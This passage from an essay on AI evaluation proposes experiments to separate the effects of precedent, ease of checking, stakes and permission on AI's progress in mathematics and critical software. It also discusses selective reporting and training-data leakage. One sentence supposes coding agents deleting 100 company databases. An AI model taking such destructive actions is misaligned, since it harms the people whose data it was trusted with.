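Some predicted limits have lasted longer. In January, Litt said he had not seen AI make an interesting new definition, conjecture a new phenomenon or develop a theory. In September, Li and Litt (2026, *Daniel Litt*) still listed theory building and finding the right questions among AI's weaknesses. Litt had named these limits before the famous results, so he was not simply raising the standard after AI had met an earlier one. But nobody can measure these limits well, and a limit can last a long time if nobody knows how to show that AI has passed it.

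### Predictions that conflict

Better evidence would come from asking what each of the four candidate explanations predicts, and looking for cases where they disagree.

| If this matters most | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Success falls with distance from known work, even with a checker | Similar success on near and distant problems when both have a checker |
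| Ease of checking | Success on the same task falls when the agent loses its feedback | Little or no fall |
| Stakes | Typical work is good, but severe errors remain too common for critical use | Severe errors are as rare as critical use requires |
| Permission | Systems that meet the standard stay unused | Companies adopt such systems soon after the evidence appears |

All four could be partly true, so the aim is to find out how much each contributes.

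### A random set of open problems

To test whether models do worse on problems with little precedent, a group independent of the AI companies could draw 400 problems at random from a large public list. Mathematicians would rate how far each problem seems from known methods, and the group would publish the problems and ratings before running any model. Each model would get the same budget for every problem. The group would publish every attempt and compare success rates on problems rated near to and far from known methods. The comparison would include only problems stated formally in Lean, so that software could check each proof.

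The mathematicians would also need to search the literature first. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 entries on a list of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier.

Rating the distance is the hardest part. Mathematicians wrote Epoch's original FrontierMath problems and rated each one for background knowledge, length of calculation and creativity. Greg Burnham of Epoch said on the podcast that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems rated higher for background and calculation, but not on those rated higher for creativity. This looks like evidence against precedent, but Litt pointed out that busy people tend to write problems they already know how to solve, so even the "creative" ones may be close to known work. Open problems avoid this difficulty, but raters would have to guess how far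 away a solution is without having seen one.

The study would be affordable. Computing would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, assuming the very rough average of $100 to $1,000 for each of OpenAI's October results. But a 6% success rate would give about 24 full solutions, enough to detect only a large effect of distance.

OpenAI's October release is the closest existing data and has a much bigger sample, but the company chose the problems and has not published the failures. Epoch AI's set of 50 open problems is public, and a program can check any proposed answer. For a program to do this, the problem must usually ask for a particular object, and Litt says some areas of algebraic geometry have no such problems. Epoch sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. A company with access could test thousands of answers in private, so its results would not be comparable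 with anyone else's.

The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems provides a useful human baseline. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts 13 resolved between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By August 2026, two more and half of another had been resolved, and AI had contributed to one and a half of these. Nobody has recorded how many models have been tried on the other problems without success.

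### The same task with and without a checker

Suppose researchers give an agent 200 tasks, half close to published work and half far from it. The agent attempts each task in two separate runs with the same budget, one with unlimited use of a checker, such as Lean or a test suite, and one without. Graders who don't know which run produced an answer judge all the answers by the same standard. If checking matters more than precedent, the agent should do better on unfamiliar tasks with a checker than on familiar tasks without one.

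Removing the checker only during the run would not show its full effect, because a model trained on checked problems may no longer need one. Most of OpenAI's October papers, for example, came without a complete Lean proof. To measure the effect on training, a company would have to train two copies of a model, giving only one of them automatic rewards in one field, and compare them on new tasks in that field. Few organisations outside the AI companies could afford to do this with a leading model.

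TasteVal comes closest to the simpler experiment, but Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on only four tasks and made the goal vaguer at the same time.

Cotra compares agents' performance on precisely and less precisely specified tasks. By March, agents had built an imperfect web browser and C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take people weeks or months. On METR's less precisely specified tasks, the best agent had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 12 hours. This difference fits the view that agents do better when their work is easy to check, but browsers and compilers are also among the best-documented programs in the world, so precedent could also explain it.

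Ease of checking does not seem to fully explain the differences between whole fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found a sharp rise in the discovery of security flaws, which are fairly easy to check because a working attack proves that a flaw exists. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. But the public record to August showed no clear acceleration in some optimisation problems that are just as easy to check. For instance, every new version of the chess program Stockfish plays 20,000 games against an old version, and its rate of improvement had not changed.

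A quick check therefore does not guarantee rapid progress. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on improving chess programs. AI companies may also keep their best optimisations secret, and a program may have few easy gains left after 13 years of improvements. An experiment that gave each field the same budget could at least rule out spending as the explanation.

### One component built twice

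A supplier of certified components could test stakes and permission together. It would choose 20 small components, such as a program that compares readings from several sensors, and have each one built twice from the same requirements, once by engineers and once by an agent working alone.

Outside assessors would look for safety-related defects, and for choices that nobody had specified or recorded, without knowing who wrote which version. Because style can reveal the author, the supplier would have to put both versions into the same format and ask the assessors at the end to guess who wrote each. The assessors should assess each version before the supplier's usual checks, to measure what the agent can do alone, and again afterwards, to see whether checks that developed around human mistakes also catch an AI's.

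The supplier would then submit both versions for approval. This step could not be blind, because a certification authority needs to know how the supplier developed the software, but the decision could be usefully compared with the blind assessors' findings. If the authority or the customers refused the AI's versions even though the assessors had found them just as good, the obstacle would be permission. If the assessors had found more defects in the AI's versions, the refusal would have a technical reason. But twenty pairs would reveal only large differences, and could not show whether either method produces a catastrophic fault once in a thousand components.

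Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest comes from two experiments with the same missile-launch problem, which students programmed for Knight and Leveson and coding agents later programmed for Ron and colleagues. The agents did better. Although they wrote more programs than the students, there were only about a third as many inputs on which two or more programs failed. But the students were mostly inexperienced, and neither group's programs went through certification. People had also been discussing the problem in print for 40 years, so the models may have learned about its pitfalls in training.

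### Severe defects per change

Researchers have to count changes as well as defects to determine whether severe errors are rare enough for critical use. They could pair each AI-written change to critical software with an AI-written change to ordinary software that is similar in size, language and age of the surrounding code. If AI falls short in critical software only because the stakes are higher, the two groups should have about the same rate of severe defects, and that rate should be acceptable only for the ordinary software. A higher rate in the critical group would suggest that critical software is also harder to write, perhaps because it depends more on timing and unusual hardware.

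Researchers would have to define a severe defect by what the program does, such as ignoring a command or sending a wrong one. If they defined it by the harm that follows, critical software would have a higher number of severe defects simply because its failures cause more harm.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 10,000 causes a severe defect, a company would need to test about 30,000 independent changes without finding a severe defect. This follows from the 3/λ rule for failure-free testing, where λ is the maximum acceptable defect rate, here 1/10,000.

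A team that merges forty changes a day would need 750 working days, about three years, to reach 30,000 changes, and would probably have replaced its model several times by then. A large company could reach that number much faster, but it would still have to find the defects. If it discovers only half of the severe ones, seeing none in 30,000 changes supports an upper limit of only one severe defect per 5,000 changes.

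An agent with a true rate of one severe defect per 20,000 changes, half the permitted rate, would probably fail this test. It would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 changes without a severe defect. At one in 100,000, the chance would be 74%. Comparing critical with ordinary software takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, researchers would need about 235,000 changes to each kind of software.

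Existing studies of agents' code changes mostly count ordinary bugs or changes that engineers later undid, and they include little critical software. OpenAI publishes success rates for agents on its internal tasks, but a success rate does not measure how bad the failures were. Waymo sets a better example by publishing its miles driven alongside its crashes. A software company could publish its number of AI-written changes alongside its severe defects.

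### Evidence that would mislead

The most common problem with the evidence is selective reporting of successes. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount of money on without success. OpenAI was more open about Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that the company had tried all six remaining Millennium problems before concentrating on the one that looked promising.

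Even a success rate can be misleading if nobody knows how the company picked the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's rate of about 9% in October was far below the 45% in an earlier announcement. The October problems may have been harder, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

A model may also have seen the answers. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit asks whether OpenAI's model drew on mathematicians' private work, though he does not show that it did. Answers can also leak unintentionally. Litt points out that a mathematician may write a benchmark problem using a new technique and later publish a paper about it, which then becomes training data. Coding benchmarks that use old bugs from public projects can leak too, because the fixes are often public. One way to detect this is to compare a model's results on problems whose solutions appeared before and after its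 training data ended. If the newer problems are equally hard, a large drop in performance on them would suggest that the model had remembered some of the older answers.

Counts of incidents mean little without a count of uses. If coding agents deleted 100 company databases in a year, that would be alarming after 10,000 working sessions and much less so after ten billion. Counts also depend on how hard people look. The security company VulnCheck, quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, found that disclosures of software flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose only 10%. Disclosures probably rose because people and AI searched harder, rather than because software suddenly became much more dangerous. Attacks can lag behind disclosures, though, so the gap may narrow.

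Low adoption of autonomous agents does not necessarily mean low ability. Only 2% of companies in the Bank of England's survey had given an agent broad autonomy, but the survey could not show how many of the other agents would have been good enough to work that way. AI companies provide better evidence because few outside rules require a person to approve their internal code, and they have strong reasons to use their own agents. If their engineers still have to check most of the agents' work, lack of permission cannot be the main reason the agents have limited autonomy.

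AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses AI companies in roughly this way. Its milestone for automated coding is the point when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 one of its forecasters moved the expected date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another made a similar change. A company could reach that point and still have people check the agents' work, so researchers should also record how many changes the company releases without anyone reading them, and what happens after those releases. If AI companies safely stop checking such changes years before banks and aircraft makers do, then stakes and permission probably explain more of the delay than a general lack of ability.
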